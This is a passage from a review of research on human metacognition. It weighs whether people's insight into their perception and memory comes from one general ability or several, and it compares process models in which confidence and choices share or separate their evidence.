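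If one faculty monitors everything, healthy people who monitor their perception well should also monitor their memory well, so M-ratios on the two tasks should correlate across people. If each kind of task has its own monitor, a person's M-ratio on one task should poorly predict their M-ratio on another. Testing this requires M-ratio or a similar measure, because AUROC2 rises with task performance. People who are good at one task are often good at others, so their AUROC2 scores could correlate just because their task performance does.

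The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two scores have in common, so a correlation of 0.3 means that the two M-ratios share only 9% of their variation. This is consistent with people having both general and specific abilities.

### Small studies with conflicting results

Two experiments from 2013 compared how well people monitored their judgements about striped patches and their memory for words. McCurdy's team tested 34 people and found a positive correlation between the two M-ratios, but Baird's team tested 52 and found none. Most other early studies also found no significant correlation between monitoring of perception and monitoring of memory, according to Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* They also describe a meta-analysis that found a correlation between perceptual tasks, including ones that used different senses,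 but only equivocal evidence for one between perception and memory. *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks* reports that people's monitoring was stable across two visual tasks, one on contrast and one on orientation, even though their performance changed.

Small samples explain part of the disagreement. If the true correlation is 0.3, a study of 52 people will fail to detect it about 42% of the time. Lee, Ruby and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, suspected that the format of the questions also mattered. McCurdy's participants chose which of two words they had seen before, whereas Baird's saw a single word and said whether they had seen it before.

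Lee and colleagues ran three online experiments, each with 100 people and 120 trials per task. Both tasks used clusters of circles as stimuli. When people chose between two clusters in both tasks, their M-ratios in the two tasks correlated at 0.31. When the memory task showed one cluster and asked whether it was old, the correlation was 0.07. When both tasks showed only one cluster, it was 0.09.

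People can compare an old cluster with a new one when they see both, but when they see only one, they need a stable standard for how familiar "old" should feel. A "no" may be especially hard to judge because the evidence for it is the absence of a memory. In the second experiment, the average meta-d' in the memory task was 1.51 after "yes" answers and 0.99 after "no" answers. Similarly, the monkeys' bets on new pictures depended on a different brain site from their bets on old ones.

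The evidence that format has an effect is suggestive but not strong. Lee and colleagues report that the correlation was significantly higher in the first experiment than in the second, but they used a one-sided test (p = 0.039), and a two-sided test would not have reached significance. The difference between the first and third experiments is even smaller.

### How noise hides a correlation

Even a large study can miss a correlation if it measures each person imprecisely. Suppose a measured M-ratio is the person's true M-ratio plus random error, and the errors on two tasks are unrelated. The errors make each score vary more across people without making the two scores vary together more. A correlation compares how much two scores vary together with how much each varies overall, so more error lowers the correlation.

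Reliability is the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from real differences between people. The observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

If the monitoring scores on two tasks each have a reliability of 0.42, the observed correlation between them would be 0.42 times the true correlation. Two tasks that depended on exactly the same monitoring ability, with a true correlation of 1, would appear to correlate at only 0.42. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.21, and a study would need about 175 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small.

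Which reliability figure to use depends on the question. If self-monitoring is a lasting trait, changes from day to day count as error, and Rahnev's low day-to-day figures apply (0.42 with 400 trials and 0.23 with 100). But if people do both tasks in one session, a tired person may monitor both badly. Tiredness then raises the correlation between the tasks, so it doesn't count as error, and the relevant error comes from having too few trials. Rahnev's comparison of odd and even trials, known as split-half reliability, measures that error (0.86 with 100 trials in each half and 0.42 with 50).

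Lee's participants did both tasks in a single session of about an hour. If the split-half reliability of their scores was about 0.86, dividing the correlation of 0.31 by it gives a true correlation of about 0.36. Dividing by the day-to-day reliability of 0.23 instead would give about 1.3, which is impossible for a correlation. The other two correlations, 0.07 and 0.09, would still be only about 0.1 after the split-half correction, so a shortage of trials probably wasn't hiding a strong relationship there. These corrections are rough because the reliabilities come from other people doing other tasks.

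A correlation between tasks within one session also can't show that people have a lasting general ability, because they may just have good and bad days that affect how well they monitor themselves on every task.

One way to deal with noise is to give people many more trials. Another is to estimate the correlation between tasks directly with a hierarchical model. The ordinary method scores each person on each task, then correlates the scores as if they were exact. A hierarchical model fits everyone's ratings on both tasks at once. It assumes that people's true M-ratios follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and estimates the correlation that best explains all the ratings. People whose M-ratios are uncertain have less influence on the estimate.

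In *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making*, Plate, Govil and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on simulated people with known abilities, who did fewer than 100 trials per task. They measured ability with a different model of confidence but found the same problem. When the true correlations between tasks were strongest, scoring each task separately gave estimates less than half the correct size, while the joint model's estimates were fairly close.

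### Four tasks and 181 people

Mazancieux and colleagues applied a hierarchical model to data from 181 young adults in Grenoble. Each person did four tasks of 40 trials. For episodic memory, they chose which of two words they had earlier studied with a cue word. For semantic memory, they answered general knowledge questions, such as which painter is the main representative of Cubism. For perception, they chose which of two circles had more dots. For executive function, they saw a string such as 7A5N2 for a second and had to add up the numbers and keep the letters, so the right answer was 14AN. After every answer, they rated their confidence from 0% to 100%.

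The table below gives the correlation in M-ratio between each pair of tasks, with 95% intervals for the hierarchical estimates. The middle column shows the ordinary correlations after a rough correction using Rahnev's split-half reliability for 50 trials.

| Pair of tasks | Ordinary correlation | Divided by 0.42 | Hierarchical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic memory and perception | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.28 (−0.03 to 0.60) |
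| Episodic and semantic memory | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.41 (0.14 to 0.66) |
| Episodic memory and executive function | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.44 (0.24 to 0.63) |
| Semantic memory and executive function | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.41 (0.16 to 0.65) |
| Perception and executive function | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.65 (0.35 to 0.89) |
| Perception and semantic memory | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.69 (0.36 to 0.94) |

Five of the six hierarchical estimates have 95% intervals entirely above zero. The exception is the estimate for perception and episodic memory, the pair disputed in the early studies, though most of its interval is also above zero. By these estimates, the two M-ratios in a pair share between 8% and 48% of their variation.

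The rough correction suggests that noise explains most of the gap between the hierarchical estimates and the lower ordinary correlations. The corrected and hierarchical estimates differ most for the correlation between the two memory tasks, at 0.12 and 0.41 respectively. In the team's own simulations, the hierarchical model recovered known correlations better than the ordinary method with 40 trials per task, and the two did about equally well with 400.

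The data raise more serious concerns. Average d' on the executive task was 2.58, which corresponds to about 90% accuracy, so a typical person made about four errors in 40 trials. M-ratio depends on how confident people are when they are wrong, and four errors provide very little information about that. *Multidomain Metacognitive Task Assessment*, a pilot study that revised some of the tasks, also reanalysed the original data and reports substantial ceiling effects and missing confidence ratings. Mazancieux and colleagues had also preregistered an analysis based on AUROC2, but switched to the hierarchical model after collecting the data. They had a good reason, because performance differed so much between the tasks, but the result did not come from a test they had fixed in advance.

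The tasks also mixed easy and hard questions. The circles differed by 1 to 25 dots, and the general knowledge questions ranged from ones nearly everyone in a pretest could answer to ones hardly anyone could. As Rahnev and Fleming showed, people can get a high M-ratio on such a mixture by noticing which trials are easy. Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that the tasks might have this in common. Most people can see that a large difference in dots is easy, and that a very famous actor is easier to name than an obscure one, but it is less obvious which arbitrary pairs of words are hard to remember. That would explain why perception correlated best with general knowledge and worst with memory for word pairs. It would also mean that the general ability is partly a sense of how hard a question is, which differs from knowing whether one's answer is right.

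### Larger studies disagree too

Two online studies have since compared short-term memory with perception, using staircases, more trials and the same kind of hierarchical model. In both, people had to recognise an item from an array they had just seen and judge which of two sets of dots or shapes was larger.

*Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition* analysed 304 adults aged 18 to 83, with at least 80 trials per task, and found that M-ratio had a correlation of 0.60 between tasks (95% interval 0.38 to 0.79). The estimate was between 0.40 and 0.67 in all six age groups. Seow, Fleming and Hauser (2025), in *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory*, analysed 327 adults with 150 trials per task and found a correlation of 0.11 (−0.10 to 0.31). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference between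 the two results is unlikely to be due to chance.

Differences between the tasks might explain the higher correlation in the age study. Its shapes stayed on the screen for three seconds, long enough to compare them deliberately, while Seow's dots disappeared after 0.3 seconds. Participants in the age study also saw their average accuracy and confidence after every 20 trials. Careless participants may also have produced some of the higher correlation. Someone who rates their confidence at random will have a low M-ratio on every task, and a few such people can make unrelated abilities look related. The age study excluded one person out of 305, for giving the same rating throughout one of the tasks. Seow and colleagues excluded 73 out of 400, many for technical faults but some for failing attention checks or hardly varying their ratings. Nobody has shown that any of these differences matters,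 though reanalysing the age study with stricter exclusions would easily test the last one.

Two other large projects point to a value in between. Lund, Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*, preregistered a study of visual perception, episodic memory and general knowledge, with a trivia task that adapted its difficulty to each person. M-ratios shared up to 15–20% of their variation between tasks, equivalent to correlations of up to about 0.4, even after the analysis controlled for cognitive ability. *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* analysed ten tasks from three studies in Denmark and Poland, with between 253 and 547 adults. It used factor analysis, a method for finding the smallest set of underlying abilities that could produce a pattern of correlations. The data fitted a model with a weak general ability, one module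 for perceptual tasks and another for cognitive tasks.

One of Lund's results doesn't fit the idea that people have a separate self-monitoring ability for each broad kind of task. The lowest correlation in that study was between two sets of trivia questions, one about nutrition and the other about global economics. The tasks looked alike, and people performed equally well on both. If a single ability covered general knowledge, this pair should have had one of the highest correlations. Lund and colleagues suggest that people start with different beliefs about how well they know each subject. For example, someone might have a good sense of the limits of their knowledge about food but not about national economies. Self-monitoring could then be specific to topics within a domain, as well as partly shared between domains.

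Plate's team extended the comparison to choices that have no right answer. They asked 128 people to choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and between safe rewards and gambles. They measured metacognitive ability as how precisely a person estimates the uncertainty in their own decisions. This precision correlated at 0.58 between the two reward tasks, and at 0.84 between two versions of a task about tilted stripes. All four correlations between a reward task and a stripe task were positive, but the evidence was substantial for only one.

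Overall confidence is much easier to measure than insight, and there is much better evidence that it is general. In Seow's study, its split-half reliability was 0.99, so measurement noise barely weakened the correlation between tasks. People's average confidence in memory correlated at 0.65 with their average confidence in perception, and at 0.48 after adjusting for the difficulty level each person reached. Some people are more confident than others about most things. It seems most likely that some are also slightly more insightful about most things, because the preregistered study and the ten-task study both support this, but Seow's result is a good reason to be less certain of it.

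### Grey matter and insight

Brain scans also fit the idea that people monitor perception and memory with different parts of the brain. In 2010, Fleming's group reported that people with better insight into their perception had more grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies of neurons, in the anterior prefrontal cortex. Other studies linked insight into memory to the precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe. This separation would explain why prefrontal damage impaired Fleming's patients' insight into their perception but not their memory.

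Noise also weakens the measured link between grey matter and insight. Grey matter changes little from day to day, so it can only be linked to the lasting part of a person's insight, and the reliability that matters is the one measured across days. Even with perfect scans, a day-to-day reliability of 0.42 would reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to about 0.32, because the true correlation is multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities (0.42 × 1). A study needs about 75 people to detect a correlation of that size reliably. If each person completes 100 trials, the reliability is 0.23 and the study needs more than 130 people.

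Few imaging studies are that large. *Thinking about thinking* (Vaccaro and Fleming, 2018) combined 47 studies of brain structure and activity, which had an average of 47 participants. Eleven of them looked for brain regions that differed between people with more and less insight. The locations they reported did not cluster anywhere more than chance would predict. At a looser statistical threshold, a cluster appeared in the right anterior prefrontal cortex, roughly where the original finding was. A meta-analysis of this kind usually needs 17 to 20 studies, so this one neither replicates nor refutes the grey-matter result. A direct replication in a few hundred people, with several sessions of testing each, would be far more informative.

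### Activity during confidence judgements

Other imaging studies measure brain activity while people rate their confidence. In 2012, Fleming's group found that several frontal regions were more active when people rated their confidence than when they made similar responses without judging themselves. Morales, Lau and Fleming used the same comparison in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (2018) to test whether rating confidence involves the same activity in perception and memory tasks.

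They analysed scans of 24 people, who chose either the brighter of two items or the one they had studied. Both tasks used the same kinds of words and abstract shapes, and average accuracy was nearly identical (77% and 78%). In half of the blocks, people rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In the other half, they pressed whichever number the computer highlighted, which required the same finger movements but no judgement.

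Morales and colleagues then trained a computer program to tell high confidence from low confidence by the pattern of activity in a given brain region. If confidence has the same pattern in both tasks, a program trained on perception should also work on memory. It did in two regions near the midline of the brain, one in the medial frontal cortex and the other in the precuneus. In the right anterior prefrontal cortex, the program was right 62% of the time on the task it had been trained on, where chance was 50%, but it did no better than chance on the other task. Morales and colleagues conclude that the brain has both general and task-specific signals of confidence.

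If a confidence signal is general, its pattern should be recognisable within each task as well as across tasks, but in the two midline regions the within-task result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. This may be because the program had only two scanning runs to learn from in the within-task test, instead of three. If so, a failure to decode confidence from a region in this experiment is weak evidence that the region doesn't represent it.

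The paper treats a correlation of −0.08 between the same people's M-ratios for perception and memory as a dissociation between the two domains, but the data are too imprecise to support that conclusion. The hierarchical estimate was 0.21, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.83, which is compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a strong positive one. Lee and colleagues calculate that a sample of 24 would have had only a 22% chance of detecting a correlation of the size they found before excluding outliers.

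The meta-analysis also found both shared and distinct activity. The medial frontal cortex and the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the frontal and temporal lobes, were active in 30 studies of judgements about memory and in 20 studies of judgements about decisions, most of them visual. The parahippocampal cortex, deep in the temporal lobes, was consistently active only in the memory studies, and the right anterior dorsolateral prefrontal cortex only in the decision studies.

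The parahippocampal cortex helps people remember, and a strong memory tends to produce both more activity there and more confidence. The activity could therefore come from remembering itself rather than from monitoring memory. Activity in the shared regions is ambiguous for a similar reason. People are usually slower and less confident on hard trials, whatever the task, and Vaccaro and Fleming acknowledge that activity that seems to follow confidence may instead follow difficulty or response time.

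Morales's experiment also tested more directly whether confidence and performance share a signal. The team checked whether the program that had learned to distinguish high from low confidence could tell right answers from wrong ones in the blocks where people gave no ratings. It could in the medial frontal cortex and the right anterior prefrontal cortex, so confidence-related activity in these regions is also informative about accuracy. It could not in the precuneus, which may represent confidence separately from the information behind the answer. However, the difference in the precuneus was only just significant (p = 0.043), without any correction for testing several regions.

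### Why separate monitors might not be separate from the task

If a very large study found no correlation between M-ratios for vision and memory, this would count heavily against a single faculty of self-monitoring. But it wouldn't show that monitoring is independent of the systems that do the tasks, because the result could occur with or without a separate monitor for each task. Without separate monitors, the visual system might produce both an answer and a level of confidence in one process, and the memory system might do the same. Confidence might then be noisier in one person's vision and in another person's memory, so the two M-ratios would be unrelated.

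A positive correlation in M-ratio between two tasks can be better evidence of a separate mechanism, provided that performance on the tasks isn't also correlated. In Mazancieux's data, people who were good at comparing dots were no better than others at general knowledge (the correlation was −0.08), yet these two tasks had the highest correlation in M-ratio of any pair. Some difference between people seems to have affected their confidence on both tasks without making them better at both.

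The correlations between tasks need not reflect insight. Everyone rated their confidence on the same percentage scale in all four tasks, so an unstable standard for what counts as 70% would lower a person's M-ratio on every task. Plate's results fit this explanation. The two reward tasks used the same rating scale and correlated well, as did the two stripe tasks, where people reported their answer and their confidence with a single button press. Correlations were weaker between tasks with different ways of reporting confidence. But using the scale consistently should have helped people equally on Lund's two sets of trivia questions, which had the lowest correlation in the study.

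Researchers could separate the two explanations by having people rate their confidence in one task and bet on their answers in the other, preferably on different days. If the correlation remained, it would be hard to attribute to how people use a rating scale or how alert they were on a particular day.

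## Could a single system produce both choices and confidence?

An unstable standard for what counts as "70% sure" is enough to lower M-ratio. So the pattern that most of the lesion and stimulation studies looked for, normal accuracy with a low M-ratio, may not require a separate monitor. Psychologists investigate this with process models, which specify every step from the stimulus to the answer and the confidence rating. A pattern is good evidence for a separate monitor only if models without one can't produce it.

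### One value for both jobs

The simplest model is the signal detection model behind d', in which one internal response, x, produces both judgements. With x measured in standard deviations from the boundary between the answers, its sign fixes the choice and its distance from zero fixes the confidence:

$$\text{choice} = \text{sign}(x) \qquad \text{confidence} = |x|$$

An observer who knows their own d' can turn that distance into a probability of being right:

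$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d'|x|}}$$

If d' is 1.68 and x is 0.5, the observer answers "right" and is 70% sure. If x is −1.5, the observer answers "left" and is 93% sure. Confidence can't fall below 50%, because the observer would have chosen the other answer if the evidence had favored it. M-ratio is 1, since the confidence rating uses all the evidence that the choice used.

Now suppose, as in Fleming's simulation, that the choice uses x itself but the rating uses a noisy copy of it:

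$$y = x + \sigma_m\,\varepsilon$$

Here ε is a random draw from a standard bell curve and σₘ is the amount of noise. The observer reports high confidence when y is more than k from zero on the side of the chosen answer. The noise is added only after x has determined the answer, so no amount of it can change d'. The table shows 100 trials for an observer with a d' of 1.68 who sets k to report high confidence on 60 of them.

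| Read-out noise (σₘ) | Confident correct answers (of 80) | Confident errors (of 20) | d' | Meta-d' | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 6 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 53 | 7 | 1.68 | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 51 | 9 | 1.68 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 1.68 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

On the dot task, Fleming's healthy participants had an average M-ratio of 0.88, and the patients with prefrontal damage had an average of 0.46. This model gives roughly those values if read-out noise rises from about 0.3 to 1.2. So a system can show the standard dissociation without ever making a second estimate of whether its answer was right.

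The equations don't specify where the noise comes from. Shekhar and Rahnev (2023), in *How Do Humans Give Confidence?*, suspect it comes mostly from the standards for each rating, which people may fail to hold steady or adjust in response to irrelevant information.

One objection is that the read-out is itself a separate part, and in a sense it is. If damage can make the read-out noisier and do nothing else, then the brain has something that serves only confidence. But this part is much simpler than a monitor, because it carries a signal without estimating anything. It is like the wire between a car's fuel tank and its gauge, which can come loose and make the reading unreliable while the engine runs normally.

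### Evidence that arrives after the choice

People sometimes know that they have just made a mistake, which the single-value model rules out. The smallest change that allows it is to let evidence keep arriving after the answer. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, write this as

$$x_{\text{conf}} = x_{\text{act}} + x_{\text{new}}$$

where x_act fixes the choice and x_new is a further sample of evidence about the same stimulus. Suppose x_act is −0.3, so the observer answers "left", and x_new is +1.1. The total is now 0.8 in favour of "right". With a d' of 1.68 for each sample, the observer should be only about 21% sure of the answer already given.

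With later evidence, M-ratio can exceed 1. If the later sample is as informative as the original one, M-ratio rises to about 1.8, and only about 2 of the 60 confident answers are wrong. Most groups in the lesion and stimulation studies scored below 1, so later evidence must usually be weak, or read-out noise must cancel its benefit. Losing the later evidence also cannot explain the prefrontal patients' scores, because it would only lower M-ratio to 1.

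A single stream of evidence, read once for the choice and again later for confidence, can explain how people detect their errors, unless they notice them too quickly for new evidence to have built up.

### Confidence that ignores the losing option

Other models depart from the ideal by leaving something out. On the positive-evidence account, which Zylberberg and colleagues proposed in 2012 and Brian Maniscalco, Megan Peters and others developed, people have separate evidence for each option. They choose the option with more evidence, but base confidence only on the evidence for the option they chose:

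$$\text{choice} = \text{the larger of } e_1 \text{ and } e_2 \qquad \text{confidence} = e_{\text{chosen}}$$

The account explains why strengthening the evidence for both options can make people more confident without making them more accurate. It can't explain how people notice their errors, because it assumes that confidence ignores evidence against the choice. In Shekhar and Rahnev's fits to two experiments, it always produced an M-ratio of about 0.5. If people do judge confidence this way, an M-ratio of 0.5 could reflect a normal strategy rather than an impairment.

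The account now looks doubtful, though. In *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (2026), Rahnev simulated a person who chose the circle with more dots and based confidence on how many dots that circle seemed to have. Accuracy was 83% with 100 dots against 80, and 52% with 100 against 99. But the simulated person reported high confidence on 27% of the easy trials and 43% of the hard ones, because the 99-dot circle often seemed to have enough dots to be chosen with high confidence. Real people are less confident on the harder pair. The simulation reproduced this pattern when confidence was based on the difference between the two circles, with high confidence on 64% of the easy trials and 48% of the hard ones.

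Rahnev also describes a different explanation, variance neglect, which needs only the single value x. Suppose a change in the stimulus doubles both the distance between the two bell curves and their spread. Then d' is still 1.68 and accuracy is still 80%. If the observer doesn't notice the change and keeps the old cut-off for high confidence, the number of high-confidence answers rises from 60 to about 80 in every 100. Many of the findings on parietal damage and electrical stimulation were changes in average confidence at constant accuracy. One system with a badly placed cut-off can produce such changes without any loss of insight.

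### Being unsure how unsure one is

In the CASANDRE model of Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris, confidence depends on how reliable the decision seems. The name stands for "confidence as a noisy decision reliability estimate". The observer divides the distance from the boundary, c, by an estimate of their own sensory noise:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{|x - c|}{\hat{\sigma}}$$

In the model, the estimate σ̂ varies from trial to trial around the true value, and meta-uncertainty is the size of this variation. If the response lies 0.84 from the boundary and the true noise is 1, an observer who estimates the noise at 0.5 gets a confidence value of 1.68, and one who estimates it at 2 gets 0.42. Both give the same answer, because dividing by a positive number never moves the response across the boundary.

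Damage that raised meta-uncertainty would therefore lower M-ratio and leave d' unchanged. The model doesn't allow for error detection, and at a fixed difficulty it can't produce an M-ratio above 1. But it contains an estimate that only confidence needs, which is slightly closer to a monitor than a noisy channel is. Confidence in this model concerns how reliable a choice is, not whether it is correct, so Plate and colleagues could apply the same equation to choices between rewards by replacing x with the difference in subjective value.

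### A monitor that watches the decision

Fleming and Daw's own proposal is the second-order model, and it comes closest to what people usually mean by a separate monitor. They introduce it with two people. An actor judges whether dots are moving left or right, and an observer, who has seen the same dots, says how likely the actor is to be right. Each has their own noisy impression of the stimulus s, which is −1 for left and +1 for right:

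$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{\text{act}} \\ x_{\text{conf}} \end{pmatrix} \sim N\!\left( \begin{pmatrix} s \\ s \end{pmatrix},\; \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_{\text{act}}^2 & \rho\,\sigma_{\text{act}}\sigma_{\text{conf}} \\ \rho\,\sigma_{\text{act}}\sigma_{\text{conf}} & \sigma_{\text{conf}}^2 \end{pmatrix} \right)$$

The two σ terms are the noise in each impression, and ρ is the correlation between the impressions. The observer sees the actor's answer, a, but not x_act, and has to combine that answer with x_conf:

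$$P(s \mid x_{\text{conf}}, a) \;\propto\; P(s \mid x_{\text{conf}})\; P(a \mid x_{\text{conf}}, s)$$

Confidence is the resulting probability that s matches the answer. Fleming and Daw suggest that people do the same with their own decisions. If ρ is 1 and the two noise levels are equal, the model reduces to the single-value model. Separability is therefore a matter of degree, and ρ helps to measure it.

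The model makes the unusual prediction that people use their own answer as evidence when they rate their confidence. In one simulation, confidence was about 70% even when the evidence used to judge confidence (x_conf) was exactly neutral, because the calculation factored in that the model's answers were usually right. Ratings should therefore be more informative after an answer than before it. Siedlecka and colleagues found this when people judged whether a word solved an anagram they had studied earlier. The influence of answers on confidence could also explain why a magnetic pulse to the premotor cortex changed confidence but not accuracy.

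The model detects an error when x_conf is strong evidence against the chosen answer. It can produce an M-ratio above 1 when x_conf is precise and partly independent of the signal behind the decision. Damage could lower M-ratio by making x_conf noisier or by raising ρ, since a monitor that shares all the decision's errors can't detect them.

| Model | Can it detect errors? | Can M-ratio exceed 1? | What would lower M-ratio but spare d'? |
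|---|---|---|---|
| Single value with noisy read-out | No | No | More read-out noise |
| Evidence after the choice | Yes | Yes | Losing the later evidence, but only down to 1 |
| Chosen option only | No | No, about 0.5 | Ignoring the losing option, without any damage |
| CASANDRE | No | No, at a fixed difficulty | More meta-uncertainty |
| Second-order | Yes | Yes | A noisier monitor, or one too closely tied to the decision |

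Four of the models in the table can produce a low M-ratio with normal accuracy by themselves, and the later-evidence model can too if its read-out is also noisy, so this result doesn't show which model is right. As the odours got easier to tell apart, Lak's rats waited longer after correct answers but less after errors. This pattern doesn't show which model is right either, because Fleming and Daw show that the single-value, later-evidence and second-order models all produce it.

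### Which model fits people's ratings

Shekhar and Rahnev fitted 14 models to three large experiments. In one, 59 people judged whether a grid held more Xs or more Os. In another, 20 people judged the tilt of patches at three contrasts. In the third, 45 people judged the direction of moving dots at eight levels of difficulty. Each person did between 1,600 and 3,500 trials. The researchers ranked the models mainly by a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

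A single-stream model with read-out noise that grows for more extreme ratings was the best model for the letters and the patches. The positive-evidence model was best for the dots, apparently because people became more confident on easier trials even when they were wrong. When Shekhar and Rahnev combined read-out noise with a direct effect of stimulus visibility, the new model scored best for the dots and not reliably worse than the best earlier model for the patches. When the models were compared separately for each person, adding read-out noise clearly improved on the single-value model for only about 54% of people.

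The second-order model came third for the letters but near the bottom for the patches and dots. Its low scores may not be evidence against a separate monitor, because a single-stream model that also converts evidence into a probability of being correct did about as badly, and both misjudged people's accuracy. The cause may be the probability calculation, or how the researchers set it up across difficulty levels. A model that skips that calculation but gives choice and confidence separate samples of evidence had the second-best score for the patches, although Shekhar and Rahnev could hardly tell its data apart from those of a rival model.

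The tasks were also poorly suited to detecting a monitor. In the patch and dot experiments, people reported their choice and confidence with a single response, so their confidence couldn't draw on an earlier answer or on later evidence. The confidence scale for the patches started at 50%, so people couldn't report that they had probably chosen wrong. When Shekhar and Rahnev simulated data from the second-order model and fitted the model to those data, they couldn't reliably recover, in any of the three designs, the parameter ρ, which measures how far confidence and choice share their evidence.

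Mamassian and de Gardelle make the difficulty precise in *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* (Mamassian and de Gardelle, 2025). They put noise and extra information into one equation. With the boundary between the answers at zero, it is

$$w = \frac{\mu + (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon_s}{\sigma_s} + \varepsilon_c$$

where μ is the true strength of the stimulus, ε_s is the sensory noise that affected the choice, σ_s is the typical size of that noise and ε_c is noise added to confidence. The boost, α, runs from 0, when confidence uses only the evidence behind the choice, to 1, when it escapes the sensory noise altogether.

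An observer with a boost of 0.2 and confidence noise of 0.5 can have the same rates of confident correct answers and confident errors as one with a boost of 1 and noise of 1.39. The first relies mostly on the evidence behind the choice, while the second has perfect access to the stimulus but much noisier confidence. Both have an M-ratio of about 1.15, based on the relation the paper finds between M-ratio and its own measure of efficiency. So an observer can have a normal or even high M-ratio despite noisy confidence, because extra information can offset the noise.

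Using more than two confidence levels or stimulus strengths can, in principle, separate noise from boost. But the simulations suggest that estimating the boost well takes about 2,000 judgements, compared with about 200 for the noise. Fleming's patients made 200 on each task. An M-ratio above 1 isn't enough to show that someone's confidence used evidence from after the choice. Among the 12 people with such a ratio in the letter and patch experiments, Shekhar and Rahnev found nobody whose ratings clearly required that evidence. In the dot experiment, the ratings of 15 out of 27 did.

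### What single neurons carry

Recordings from neurons can show whether the signals behind a choice also carry information about confidence. Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons in the Parietal Cortex*, had monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots was moving and answer with an eye movement. On some trials the monkeys could take a smaller, certain reward instead. Many of the neurons fired strongly before one answer and weakly before the other. When a monkey took the certain reward, they fired at a rate in between. One would expect this pattern if the activity represented a single quantity behind both choice and confidence, with extreme values for clear decisions and intermediate values for doubtful ones.

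Brain stimulation experiments give some causal support for the idea that choices and confidence draw on the same evidence, because disturbing the sensory evidence affects both. Rahnev describes an experiment by Fetsch and colleagues in which weak currents in a motion-sensitive area of monkeys' brains lowered accuracy and raised confidence. A magnetic pulse to the human visual cortex had a similar effect. Both teams argued that stimulation made the visual signal noisier, which would make choices less accurate. It would also raise confidence if the brain didn't allow for the extra noise, as in variance neglect.

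In the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, by contrast, Masset and colleagues found single neurons that carried confidence whether the rat was judging odours or sounds. Their activity also predicted how long the rat would wait for its reward and how it would adjust its choices on later trials. These neurons seem to represent confidence in a form that the brain can use for more than one purpose, so they can't simply be carrying the odour evidence. Lak's experiment had already shown that silencing the region disrupts waiting but not odour judgements.

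This is good evidence for a stage that is used for confidence but not for the choice. It is weaker evidence for a monitor with separate information about the stimulus, because a general-purpose read-out of x would also give the same signal for odours and sounds. Fleming and Daw cite slightly more suggestive recordings from the frontopolar cortex of monkeys, where neurons encoded the chosen response differently after correct answers than after errors, before the monkey got any feedback. The second-order model requires this kind of combination of the answer with evidence about whether it was appropriate, though evidence arriving after the choice could produce the same difference.

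### Would a reverse case settle it?

None of the lesion studies found a clear case of impaired performance with intact monitoring. The nearest human example is probably the methadone group, whose word memory was worse than the controls' but whose M-ratio was the same on one version of the calculation. A convincing case would fill this gap in the evidence, but it would be less decisive than one might hope.

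The single-value model predicts such cases. Suppose that damage to the visual system doubles the variance of x. Then d' falls from 1.68 to 1.19. The ratings use the same x, so meta-d' also falls to 1.19, and M-ratio stays at 1. Damage at the read-out lowers M-ratio but leaves d' unchanged. A single chain of processing, damaged at different points, can therefore produce both halves of a double dissociation. This is consistent with the proof that a cross-over rules out a single underlying process, because two kinds of noise vary here, though neither belongs to a separate monitor. M-ratio corrects for accuracy, so a normal score in a poor performer means only that the person uses the remaining evidence normally when rating confidence.

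A fall in d' with no fall in meta-d' would be far more informative. If a patient's d' dropped from 1.68 to 0.84 while meta-d' stayed at 1.5, M-ratio would be about 1.8. Read-out noise can't produce that ratio, because a noisy copy of the evidence never contains more information than the original. Confidence would have to draw on information that the choice did not use.

Healthy people show a mild version of this when they rush, press the wrong key and know at once that they did. An electrical signal over the front of the brain, the error-related negativity, appears around the moment of the mistaken response. Fleming and Daw think that error detection may sometimes be too fast to rely on evidence that accumulates after the decision, in which case the brain must hold evidence against the answer in parallel. They also mention reports of "blind insight", in which people perform near chance but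 can still tell their correct answers from their errors. Fleming and Lau argue that nobody can identify lucky guesses, but this depends on confidence resting on the same evidence as the answer, and blind insight would be possible if the two rest on different evidence.

Evidence that arrives after the answer remains the obvious rival explanation, and Mamassian and de Gardelle suggest testing it by varying the time between the answer and the confidence rating. If M-ratio stayed well above 1 when people gave the answer and the rating at the same time, at a single difficulty and after the stimulus had gone, that would be strong evidence that confidence has a source of its own.

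### How much separation the evidence requires

Confidence ratings and accuracy scores, even from very large experiments, show only that self-monitoring and performance can vary independently. The case for distinct mechanisms comes from combining the models with the animal experiments. Every workable model includes a step that is necessary for confidence but not for the choice, and silencing the orbitofrontal cortex in rats seems to interfere with such a step. That step could be as simple as a read-out or a steady standard for what counts as "sure". Fast error detection is the best reason to think that people also make something like a second evaluation of the choice, but nobody has yet shown that a separate system does this rather than the same system a moment later.

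The models can't show whether performance requires self-monitoring. As read-out noise increases without limit, M-ratio approaches 0 and accuracy stays at 80%, but only because the equations include no effect of confidence on answers.

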